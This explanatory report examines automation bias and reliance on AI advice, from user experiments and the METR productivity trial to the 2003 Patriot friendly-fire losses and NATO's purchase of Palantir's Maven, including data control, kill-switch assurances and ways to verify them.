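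Better scores might help, but Nalisnick and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people did better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed than when it was accurate, and another in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were accurate. A team should test whether a display improves the team's decisions, since staff may like a feature that makes them check less. The participants here had degrees but did not work in medicine, so clinicians might use the same scores more selectively.

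### Deciding first, and training

Designers can require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which are features meant to make people think before they accept a recommendation. In their review of earlier work, Lu and colleagues report that such features significantly reduce overreliance but can increase underreliance. The ChatBench participants answered first and gave the AI too little weight, but that analysis cannot show whether answering first was the reason.

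Deciding first therefore suits tasks where the AI makes serious mistakes that staff can catch. It suits a highly accurate system less well, unless the team needs the independent answers for another purpose, such as measuring its own resisting rate or keeping up skills it will need when the system fails.

Training has a better record. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which teaching people how an AI behaves before they used it reduced misplaced reliance, but they note that AI literacy lessons have helped only some kinds of people. Training in the task alone was not enough in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where everyone completed a module on effective praise and the AI still misled them. A team could instead show staff some of the system's past outputs, including its typical errors, and have them guess which are wrong before revealing the answers.

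### Updates that undo what people have learned

What staff learn about a system's errors can become outdated with the next version. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a user study by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which an improved AI made the team perform worse. People had learned when to override the old version, and the new one made mistakes in cases where they had learned to trust the AI.

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and all 20 errors involve one recognisable kind of patient. Staff handle those 20 patients themselves, get 18 right, and accept the AI's answer for the rest, for a total of 98. An update then raises the AI's accuracy to 85%. It gets only 5 of those 20 patients wrong, but it also gets 10 of the other 80 wrong. If staff keep dividing the cases the same way, they get 88 right, down from 98.

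Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 70 of 80, or 88%. A team that has kept its test cases can calculate this itself, and should read the cases that the new version newly gets wrong. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues used online workers and an artificial task with errors that were easy to learn. Real errors are harder to learn, so staff may lose less from an update, but they will also take longer to notice that their habits no longer suit the system.

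### How well people judge their own reliance

These experiments rarely include military staffs. The largest study in a national security setting, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries on identifying aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

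The study compares different people at one moment, so it cannot show that a course would move an individual along that curve. It does suggest caution about short introductions that teach officers what a system can do but not how it fails. Officers also have training, orders and responsibility for the outcome, which an online survey cannot reproduce.

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, resemble professionals at work more than the participants in the other experiments do. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they already knew, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

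That slowdown is a poor guide for decisions about today's tools. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most.

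The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is the more lasting warning, because teams usually decide whether to keep a tool by asking the people who use it. To find out whether an assistant saves time, a software team has to record the hours worked, including those spent checking and fixing what the assistant wrote.

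## The Patriot battery that shot down a British aircraft in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army crew in Kuwait accepted a wrong recommendation from its Patriot missile system and killed two British airmen who were returning to base. The stakes were far higher than in an online experiment, where volunteers lose little when they accept a wrong recommendation.

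The crew operated a battery of Patriot, an air defence system from the American company Raytheon. Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire missiles at those classified as hostile. The computer used rules written by engineers, not machine learning. People can read such rules more easily than a trained model, but that did not help this crew. The case is still relevant to trust in AI because the crew had about a minute to act on a classification, little to check it against, and no training in the errors that earlier tests had revealed.

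### How the battery came to fire

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Before the flight, ground staff had tested its Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded signal from friendly forces with a coded reply. The crew checked the IFF switches again on the way home. They had just begun their descent and were at nearly 18,000 feet.

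The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile and the rules allowed them to defend themselves, so they fired.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. These figures may measure different intervals. The time matters because the RAF inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified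 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### Eight contributory factors

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors but did not assign them to the parties involved. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, traced the failures to each level of command, from the battery to the joint headquarters. The last column simplifies that analysis, treating the RAF as the Patriot crew's ally.

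| Factor | What went wrong | Where it mainly arose |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat | Machine |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft | Coalition planning |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Crew, through US Army training |
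| Missing communications equipment | The battery lacked a full picture of the airspace | Coalition planning |
| Unloaded IFF codes | The battery could use only one of two identification methods | Crew, hampered by the missing equipment |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | Ally |
| Flight routes and airspace control | Planners ignored the batteries' positions and the reach of their missiles | Coalition planning |
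| Instructions for flying without IFF | They misled aircrew | Ally or coalition planning |

The criteria were broad because the US Army sends Patriot batteries all over the world. As a result, a Tornado descending towards its own airfield met them. McCarthy points out that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand if their battalion headquarters had sent any, so the error did not come from the machine alone. The rules of engagement then let the crew act on the classification in self-defence. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

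The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Ministry calls the battery "autonomous", meaning that its crew operated it without direct links to headquarters. It could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which McCarthy thinks would have been too slow to check a track. Commanders knew about the limited communications but let the battery operate because it was protecting troops from missile attack. The inquiry thought that with more information, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

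Coalition aircraft used two IFF codes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, perhaps because of the missing links. The inquiry concluded that the lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, but how much more likely depends on what had failed in the Tornado. The best explanation was a power failure, and if that disabled the whole IFF system, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 signal either.

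The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return. If planners had considered where the batteries were and their missiles' range, they might have given it a different route. Liaison officers worked at both the air and land headquarters, but McCarthy found little sign that they had coordinated the two sets of plans.

### What a missing reply meant

A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or the wrong code also fails to reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem.

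The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If identification friend or foe (IFF) had failed on just 1% of those sorties, 410 friendly flights would have been unable to reply, or about 46 for every missile. An object's flight path also helps to identify it, but with so many friendly aircraft flying, a missing IFF reply alone should have been treated as weak evidence of a missile. Similarly, when most patients do not have sepsis, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

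The crew's own IFF check also added less evidence than it seemed to. Patriot already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles, so signalling the same faulty transponder again mostly repeated that evidence. A better check would have used information that did not depend on the transponder, such as the flight plan or another unit's tracking data. The Cove notes that the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF, and that the crew might have overridden the classification if they had known the two were together.

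The Tornado may not have answered any IFF signals during the mission. The inquiry found no firm evidence that it had. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft did not report or log a fault. McCarthy asks why nobody noticed, since controllers commonly send IFF signals to aircraft entering their airspace. Coordination failed as well as equipment. The battery treated a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, but nobody made sure that a friendly crew would be told if their aircraft was not replying.

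### What the aircrew could not know

The Patriot crew could at least have held their fire, but the two airmen depended on an ally's system that they did not operate. They had no say in its criteria and no way to challenge its classification of their aircraft.

The aircrew had procedures for flying without IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed, and the cockpit might not show some power failures. Nothing in the Ministry's account suggests the aircrew knew that the nearby battery lacked Mode 1 codes and a data link, and they would not have been able to see this from the cockpit.

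The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF after take-off by exchanging a signal and reply with a controller, and that the Tornado's warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The test is a form of local validation, because the people who depend on the equipment check that it works between them. It would probably have exposed the Tornado's fault, but it would not have exposed the battery's missing codes, which the aircrew could have learned about only from the Americans. Allies sharing airspace therefore also need to tell one another when an air defence unit is operating without its usual safeguards.

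### The loss of the F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how a precaution contributed. After the Tornado's loss, batteries kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before it fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

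The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board says instead that the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the precaution worked only if the director remembered which mode the batteries were in, and he either didn't know or forgot.

The US Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Within about two weeks, the coalition had gone from relying on the system too much to hardly being able to use it. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

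### What two friendly engagements in eleven can show

Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, reports three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements (25%). That count includes the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired and the battery did not. Two in 11 is therefore the better figure for the share of Patriot engagements that were against friendly aircraft.

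With only 11 engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Even that range assumes the engagements were comparable, although commanders changed the procedures between the two losses.

The 18% also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and shot down the same two friendly aircraft, those aircraft would have made up about 2% of its targets, with the same number of deaths. Patriot shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, about one in 20,000, so the 18% is not the share of observed friendly aircraft that it fired on. The Defense Science Board reasons that some 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone.

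A crew can learn more by dividing the engagements by classification. Patriot classified ten targets as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. It classified only one as an anti-radiation missile, and that was the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but Patriot's success against ballistic missiles could not justify trusting it to recognise anti-radiation missiles either.

### From design choices to automation bias

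Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the losses at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss. Vane worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. In 2004 Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

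Hawley's answer is a chain that begins years before the war:

1. Designers automated tasks without working out what remained for the operators, or whether people could do it. Patriot had inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was far less to confuse it than in the crowded airspace over Kuwait.
2. Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the knowledge did not reach operator training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but never tested whether they could.
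3. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged the Army to teach crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.
4. Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions.
5. Crews therefore went to war prone to automation bias.

Hawley's account is persuasive about the Army, partly because he had warned of these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper and also blames his own profession. Specialists in the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it had assessed Patriot for about 20 years, but Hawley found no discussion of these problems in their reports.

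It is less clear that the crew who shot down the Tornado showed automation bias themselves. They carried out the IFF check they had available and had little else to consult. Waiting would probably have shown that the classification was wrong, but if the track had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. Investigators who already know it was a Tornado can easily underestimate that risk. The bias is easier to see in the doctrine, which established how far crews should trust Patriot before this track ever appeared.

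Ding puts more weight on how the Army bought its software. Raytheon worked from requirements fixed at the start, and users gave feedback only when the system was nearly complete. Ding gives an earlier example of knowledge that did not reach users in time. In 1991, Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the computer less precise the longer it ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer.

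Ding and Hawley disagree about whether such accidents can be prevented. In 2017 Hawley called the 2003 losses "normal accidents", a term for failures that a complex system will sooner or later produce. Ding thinks the normal-accident view neglects predictable problems that developers could have fixed. The evidence on misclassification favours Ding, since the tests had found that problem. But better software development would not have delivered the battery's communications equipment or repaired the Tornado's transponder.

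### A blameless crew and a faulty doctrine

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. Its investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Nobody was charged or disciplined. The RAF inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules.

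The US Army's own inquiry was much harsher about the crew's preparation. According to Hawley, it criticised training that favoured drills over judgement and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The crew did what the Army had taught them, so the people who wrote the doctrine and planned the training could still be at fault even though the crew was cleared.

In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair, arguing that the board relied on hindsight and that both crews had acted as the Army had trained them to.

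A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. That may be true of the Tornado shootdown in the narrow sense that the aircraft matched the programmed criteria, but those criteria were too broad for Iraq. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators trusted Patriot's choice of targets too much and could have had more say without much delay. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, said that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives, and he hoped the accidents would not lead to changes that slowed future operations.

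### Tests of the revised software

The Army developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. It also tried a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, which would give more people fuller information and take over the decision to fire. Hawley's team observed the test unit's training from late 2005 to mid-2006, and then the test.

Simulated friendly fire, and the conditions that lead to it, were still "all-too-frequent". Tracks disappeared or did not match between units, and network links failed. Hawley gives no count, so readers cannot compare the rate with the rate during the war. The test unit was also poorly trained, and he acknowledges that this makes it impossible to say how much of the trouble came from the software rather than the crews. Planners scripted some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the test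 even less informative.

The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided, but Hawley says the request to release it barely addressed these problems. Evaluators could require a weapons programme's managers to submit a plan for correcting faulty equipment, but they had no authority to make the Army's training commands correct faulty training. The Army could therefore upgrade the software without preparing crews to use it.

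### What became of the Defense Science Board's advice

The Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But the Board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

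It recommended that the military fix Mode 4, give air defence units a better shared picture of the airspace, and give operators more control over Patriot's major actions. It also called for extra protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley points out that more human control has limits, because people closely supervising every engagement could not keep up with a large missile attack.

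Public evidence on adoption is incomplete. The Cove reports that IFF checks before take-off changed almost immediately in 2003. The shared picture has been harder to achieve. Colonel Tony Behrens, a career air defence officer in the US Army, writes in an undated paper that the US services still struggle to make their air defence systems and organisations work together.

By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added oversight of decisions to fire. Crews trained on incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the system's classifications. But their training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. The Air Force still held the authority to fire. In tests of new software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when crews faced unscripted events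 they had not trained for.

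## NATO's purchase of Maven and the members that declined it

NATO's military headquarters run their own version of Maven, a system from the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radar and other sensors and helps staff plan operations and choose targets. US forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. A NATO member that declines Maven still has to operate alongside headquarters that use it, whereas a hospital that dislikes a supplier's terms can look for another supplier and have little more to do with the first.

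### Six months from requirement to purchase

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys much of the alliance's software, finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), NATO acquired the system only six months after outlining the requirement. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called that "insane by defence standards", because military software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is often out of date by then.

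The purchase was presumably fast partly because NATO held no competition. Rozouvan (2025), in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reports that the allies agreed to buy from Palantir alone, and that SHAPE described Maven as already proven in nine NATO nations. That is useful evidence that the software runs, but NATO's headquarters have different data and staff from those nations, much as Michigan's patients differed from those Epic used to develop its sepsis alarm.

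The Vanguard USA (2026) notes that one outlet put the price of NATO's purchase at €480 million, while another reported that neither side had disclosed it. The €480 million figure may be a mix-up with the $480 million Maven contract that the US Army awarded Palantir in 2024.

NATO chose a slower process for its new air command system than for Maven. In July 2026 it gave contracts to Palantir, Anduril and Athea after a competition. Each company will install its product in NATO's own environments, where NATO will evaluate it against operational requirements and realistic missions before choosing one, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026). Validating Maven locally before buying it would have taken longer, but it would have given the members evidence to debate.

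### What the June 2026 declaration certifies

Maven reached what NATO calls "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. Later dates also circulate because NATO announced it more than once. NCIA confirmed the milestone to SHAPE in a letter of 26 June, SHAPE issued a press release on 30 June, and the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) repeated the news on 12 August.

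Some reports dropped the word "technical" from the milestone's name. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, calls it full operational capability, which could suggest that NATO had also shown how well its staffs work with the system. NCIA told SHAPE by letter that Maven met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's announcement does not list these requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they limit how often the system may make errors such as misidentifying a vehicle.

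NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared Maven to operate on the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs SHAPE's Maven task force, said the accreditation authorises NATO to use Maven "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". Security accreditation assesses whether a system protects the information on it. A secure system can still give bad advice, as Epic's sepsis alarm did at Michigan.

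The declaration therefore certifies technical readiness and security, but it gives no evidence about whether commanders make better decisions with Maven. Three months earlier, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's joint headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

### The testing that NATO has made public

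NATO says it tested Maven extensively over the preceding year, but its public accounts mostly describe how the system was used. At the alliance's 2025 interoperability exercise, officials planned to demonstrate Maven but not to test it officially alongside other systems, citing technical reasons. NATO had introduced Maven that May in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence, according to Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026). *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, published by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, described another exercise, Steadfast Duel 2025, as a crucial step towards full capability.

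The largest public example is Steadfast Deterrence 2026, a nine-day exercise with about 8,000 participants that ended on 13 May. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 concludes* (2026) reports that nearly 550 staff at the centre used Maven, and that every headquarters in Allied Command Operations was using it to improve its awareness and decision-making. The centre's commander said the tests covered automated scripting and the responses of the opposing forces. Those functions help the centre run an exercise, which is very different from recommending a target to a commander.

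Other published figures measure activity. AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports more than 10,000 users. David told a conference in June 2026 that NATO had connected 15 systems to Maven in under a year and had just under 50 new applications. But later that month he wrote that NATO had built and deployed more than 50 during 2025. None of these figures measure how often the system was wrong or whether staff noticed. NATO may have classified results that do.

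An exercise is a good place to find out, because the people who write the scenario know where every simulated unit is. They could randomly assign half the planning cells to Maven and half to the older tools, then compare the plans. They could also plant 60 errors in the Maven picture, such as outdated locations, and count how many the staff catch before acting on them. If staff caught 45, the true detection rate would probably be between about 62% and 85%, which is precise enough for a commander to judge whether the checking works at all. It would be better not to use Maven to write the scenario for its own test, since scripted data may be tidier than the data it would receive in a war.

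### The case for buying it

Maven's supporters in NATO cite speed and the need for a common picture. "We're drowning with data," David said in the speech reported in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), and he argued that AI applied to only one system cannot give commanders the whole picture. His colleague Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who leads the task force's AI work, contrasts Maven with Federated Mission Networking, NATO's long-running effort to connect national systems through shared standards. He describes that effort's progress as incremental and hard, and says the Maven team reaches milestones in days or weeks.

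NATO has a strong technical reason to want a common picture. Its older data link, Link 16, mostly shares finished tracks, meaning objects that one radar has already confirmed. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* (2026) explains that each radar discards echoes it can't identify with confidence, even though several weak echoes from different places might together reveal a target. The lack of a shared picture also contributed to the Tornado's loss in 2003.

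Supporters also say there was nothing else to buy. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French head of Allied Command Transformation, which helps NATO adapt to new technology, told Politico that as far as he knew Palantir had no competitor. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, carried his remarks. ECFR points to one possible exception, Ukraine's Delta, which connects sensors, weapons and units across all its armed forces. But Ukraine is not a NATO member, and ECFR agrees that no ally except the United States has integrated its forces digitally on the same scale.

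Some independent analysts reached a similar conclusion about data sharing in general. Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) accepts that Europe's heavy dependence on American infrastructure is risky, but says the only viable option at present is a NATO-wide approach strengthened by British and EU strategies.

### Germany's objection

Germany and France belong to the alliance that bought Maven but have not adopted it for their own forces. Their objections differ.

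In Reuters' *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026), Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber defence, says Germany is interested in functions like the software's for its own database, but that it is "simply inconceivable at the moment" to give industry staff access to the database. Digital Today reports that he objects to how the system is operated, particularly the involvement of outside personnel linked to Palantir.

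Louis Mosley, who leads Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, has since responded that customers decide whether Palantir employees help run the system, and that any who do are citizens of the customer's country with the required security clearance. A German engineer with clearance is easier to accept than an American one, but is still an industry employee. To meet Daum's objection, Palantir would have to show that the German military could install, run and repair the software without any company employee seeing the data.

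According to Digital Today, Germany already uses analysis that NATO and some members produce with Maven. German staff therefore depend on Maven for some of their information without even the access that a customer gets. Germany protected its databases by declining to buy the system, but its staff still have to judge Maven's outputs.

### The French alternatives

French generals talk more about sovereignty and standards. In April 2026 General Benoît Desmeulles, who commands a French army corps, described work on "a sovereign system that will essentially be the equivalent of Maven". C4ISRNET's *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven* (2026) reports that the system might be ready within months and available for exercises in September 2027.

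Euronews (2026) reports that France planned to test Arcadia, a system it had developed with French firms, at NATO's interoperability exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June. General Patrick Justel, the deputy chief of staff of the French Army, called Arcadia "our response to Maven" and asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly" or look elsewhere. In a Defense News article reposted by UNDEF, Argentina's defence university, he said that several members had questions about how well other systems could work with Palantir's. He also said that Arcadia follows Federated Mission Networking standards.

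David says that NATO's Maven also complies with NATO standards, including two for labelling data. France and the Maven team may disagree mainly about what should come first. France wants agreed standards that any supplier can build to, while the Maven team wants to get a system working soon and pursue standardisation alongside it. Public results from the exercise in Poland would help show whether the two systems can exchange data in practice and whether Arcadia is more than a promising prototype.

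Concern about Palantir extends beyond military headquarters. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. A French parliamentary report summarised in Theatrum Belli's *Les dépendances militaires de la France vis-à-vis de l'étranger* warns that once NATO installs Maven throughout its command structure, European systems will have no room. France's domestic intelligence agency is slowly moving from Palantir to the French company ChapsVision. The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) notes that Palantir signed a three-year extension with the agency in December.

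### Control over data and replaceable suppliers

Vandier accepts that Europe depends on American technology for now. Europe lacks high-performance chips and enough cloud capacity, and he says European companies must show that they can offer something viable in months or years rather than decades. His narrower, short-term aim is for Europeans to own and control their data, including intellectual property, and to decide what to share and with whom. He also wants companies to build systems that work together, so that an ally can replace one supplier with another.

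The Maven team says NATO already has the first part. According to David, NATO owns its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. Lubecke describes how an ally can attach rules to what it contributes. If a country supplies a satellite image marked "not for targeting", a tag on the image can keep it out of the targeting software altogether. This is better than relying on an analyst to remember the restriction, provided the tag is correct and every later tool enforces it.

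General Dominique Luzeaux, the digital adviser to Vandier's command, told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath in March 2026 that people are wrong to concentrate on data, because a weakness in any part of a digital system makes the whole system vulnerable (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 7*, 2026). He divides these systems into data, connections, storage and computing, and the applications that use them. No country controls every part, so he would sort dependencies into critical, sensitive and negotiable ones and make them reversible. He estimates that rebuilding a degree of independence in the critical areas would take five to ten years.

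Maven may become harder to replace as it succeeds. David expects hundreds of people across the alliance to be building software on it by the end of 2026. Each application that NATO staff build makes Maven more useful to them, but a new supplier would have to reproduce it or persuade its users to do without it. NATO could make switching easier by keeping its data in formats that other products can read and by requiring each application to come with a description of what it does. It could also move one or two applications to a rival system every year to find out how long that takes.

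### The promise that nobody can switch it off

In October 2026, Ukraine reported restrictions on Starshield, a military service that uses SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The report mattered to European governments because Ukraine depended on an American service in wartime and it was unclear who had restricted it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decides any limits. President Trump replied that he had not restricted it and did not think Musk had. On 24 October, Musk said that SpaceX had slowed Starlink in Ukraine, while Kyiv reported that speeds had recovered. Some officials suspected a political motive, but according to Exame, nobody has established one.

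In a Reuters interview on 21 October, Mosley called the news about Starlink extremely concerning. He said that "there are no kill switches" in Maven and that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn it off remotely. The Vanguard USA, which relays the interview, also quotes him as saying that customers can run the software without Palantir.

The claim is plausible because of how the two products work. A satellite service needs the provider's network every second, so whoever runs the network can slow it for a particular user. NATO's copy of Maven runs on NATO's servers, and a program on a disconnected server cannot receive a command from Washington. But as Exame points out, the assurance comes from Palantir and is not an independent technical finding. NATO could check it in at least four ways:

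| Check | What NATO would do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operation without a connection | Cut all outside links to a working copy for longer than any licence period | A hidden trigger that nothing in the trial sets off |
| Control of updates | Try each update on a separate copy first, and keep the means to go back | Security flaws that build up if NATO stops updating |
| Independent code review | Have outside experts read the source code and confirm that the installed program comes from it | Flaws the experts overlook, and changes in later versions |
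| Rehearsed loss of support | Send Palantir's staff away for several weeks while NATO staff repair planted faults | A longer loss, or one during heavy fighting |

A one-week disconnected test would prove little, because software that has to renew its licence every 30 days would pass it and then fail in its fifth week offline. The code review matters because tests can miss a backdoor, but even with full access to the code, a review may be incomplete. Luzeaux told the inquiry that users of open-source software often cannot check all of it, although anyone may read it.

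Fiona Bradley, a Palantir employee, told AFCEA's magazine that NATO owns all of the software in its version of Maven. If that means NATO holds the source code and may change it, the alliance is in a much stronger position than an ordinary licence-holder. Neither her remarks nor David's make clear whether this is so, but the contract would.

### What the promise leaves open

Maven needs repairs, security fixes and updates whenever a connected system changes. If Palantir stopped providing them, the software would keep running for a while and then become steadily less reliable, so NATO could lose the use of it without anyone switching it off. Luzeaux warned that a data centre without documentation and skilled operators is an empty shell, and much the same is true of a command system. The rehearsal in the last row of the table would show roughly how many weeks or months NATO could keep using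 Maven without Palantir's support.

Export law also lets Washington restrict how other countries use a weapon without disabling it. Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which the French call SCALP. According to ECFR, Ukraine could not at first use them against targets inside Russia, because the mission-planning software and data fell under US arms-export rules and required American approval. Whether these rules apply in the same way to NATO's Maven depends on the contract and the export licences, which members could ask to see before relying on the system for an operation that Washington opposes.

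Maven also contains other companies' products. NATO says Maven can work with any AI model, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta. A model stored on NATO's servers would keep working if its maker withdrew, but one that NATO uses through the maker's own service would not. If a model were replaced, some of what staff had learned about its errors would not apply to the new one.

Maven also needs outside information. ECFR notes that the United States temporarily suspended intelligence and military assistance to Ukraine in March 2025. If the United States withheld satellite data from NATO, Maven would still display a map, but with less on it, and staff might not realise what was missing. Mosley's assurance is about the software, so it could be true in all of these cases.

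ECFR proposes letting every participating government read the code of shared military software, and having an independent multinational authority certify and distribute it. It compares this to Linux, which many companies use and adapt but none controls. If Washington refuses, ECFR thinks the EU and its closest partners should build their own architecture despite the high cost. Its main example is American software for drones, not Maven, but the argument applies to any system that allies share and one country controls. However, a headquarters that needs a common picture this year cannot wait for a new authority to produce the software.

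### When a supplier limits its own military

European officials worry that an American supplier or its government could restrict what allies do. In early 2026 the Pentagon had a similar complaint about Anthropic, which had provided its Claude models to the US military under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

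The Pentagon argued that the government, which answers to voters and the courts, should decide how to use military technology. It also argued that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker may object during an operation, and that law and policy already governed both disputed uses. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could learn about Americans from data the government can legally buy.

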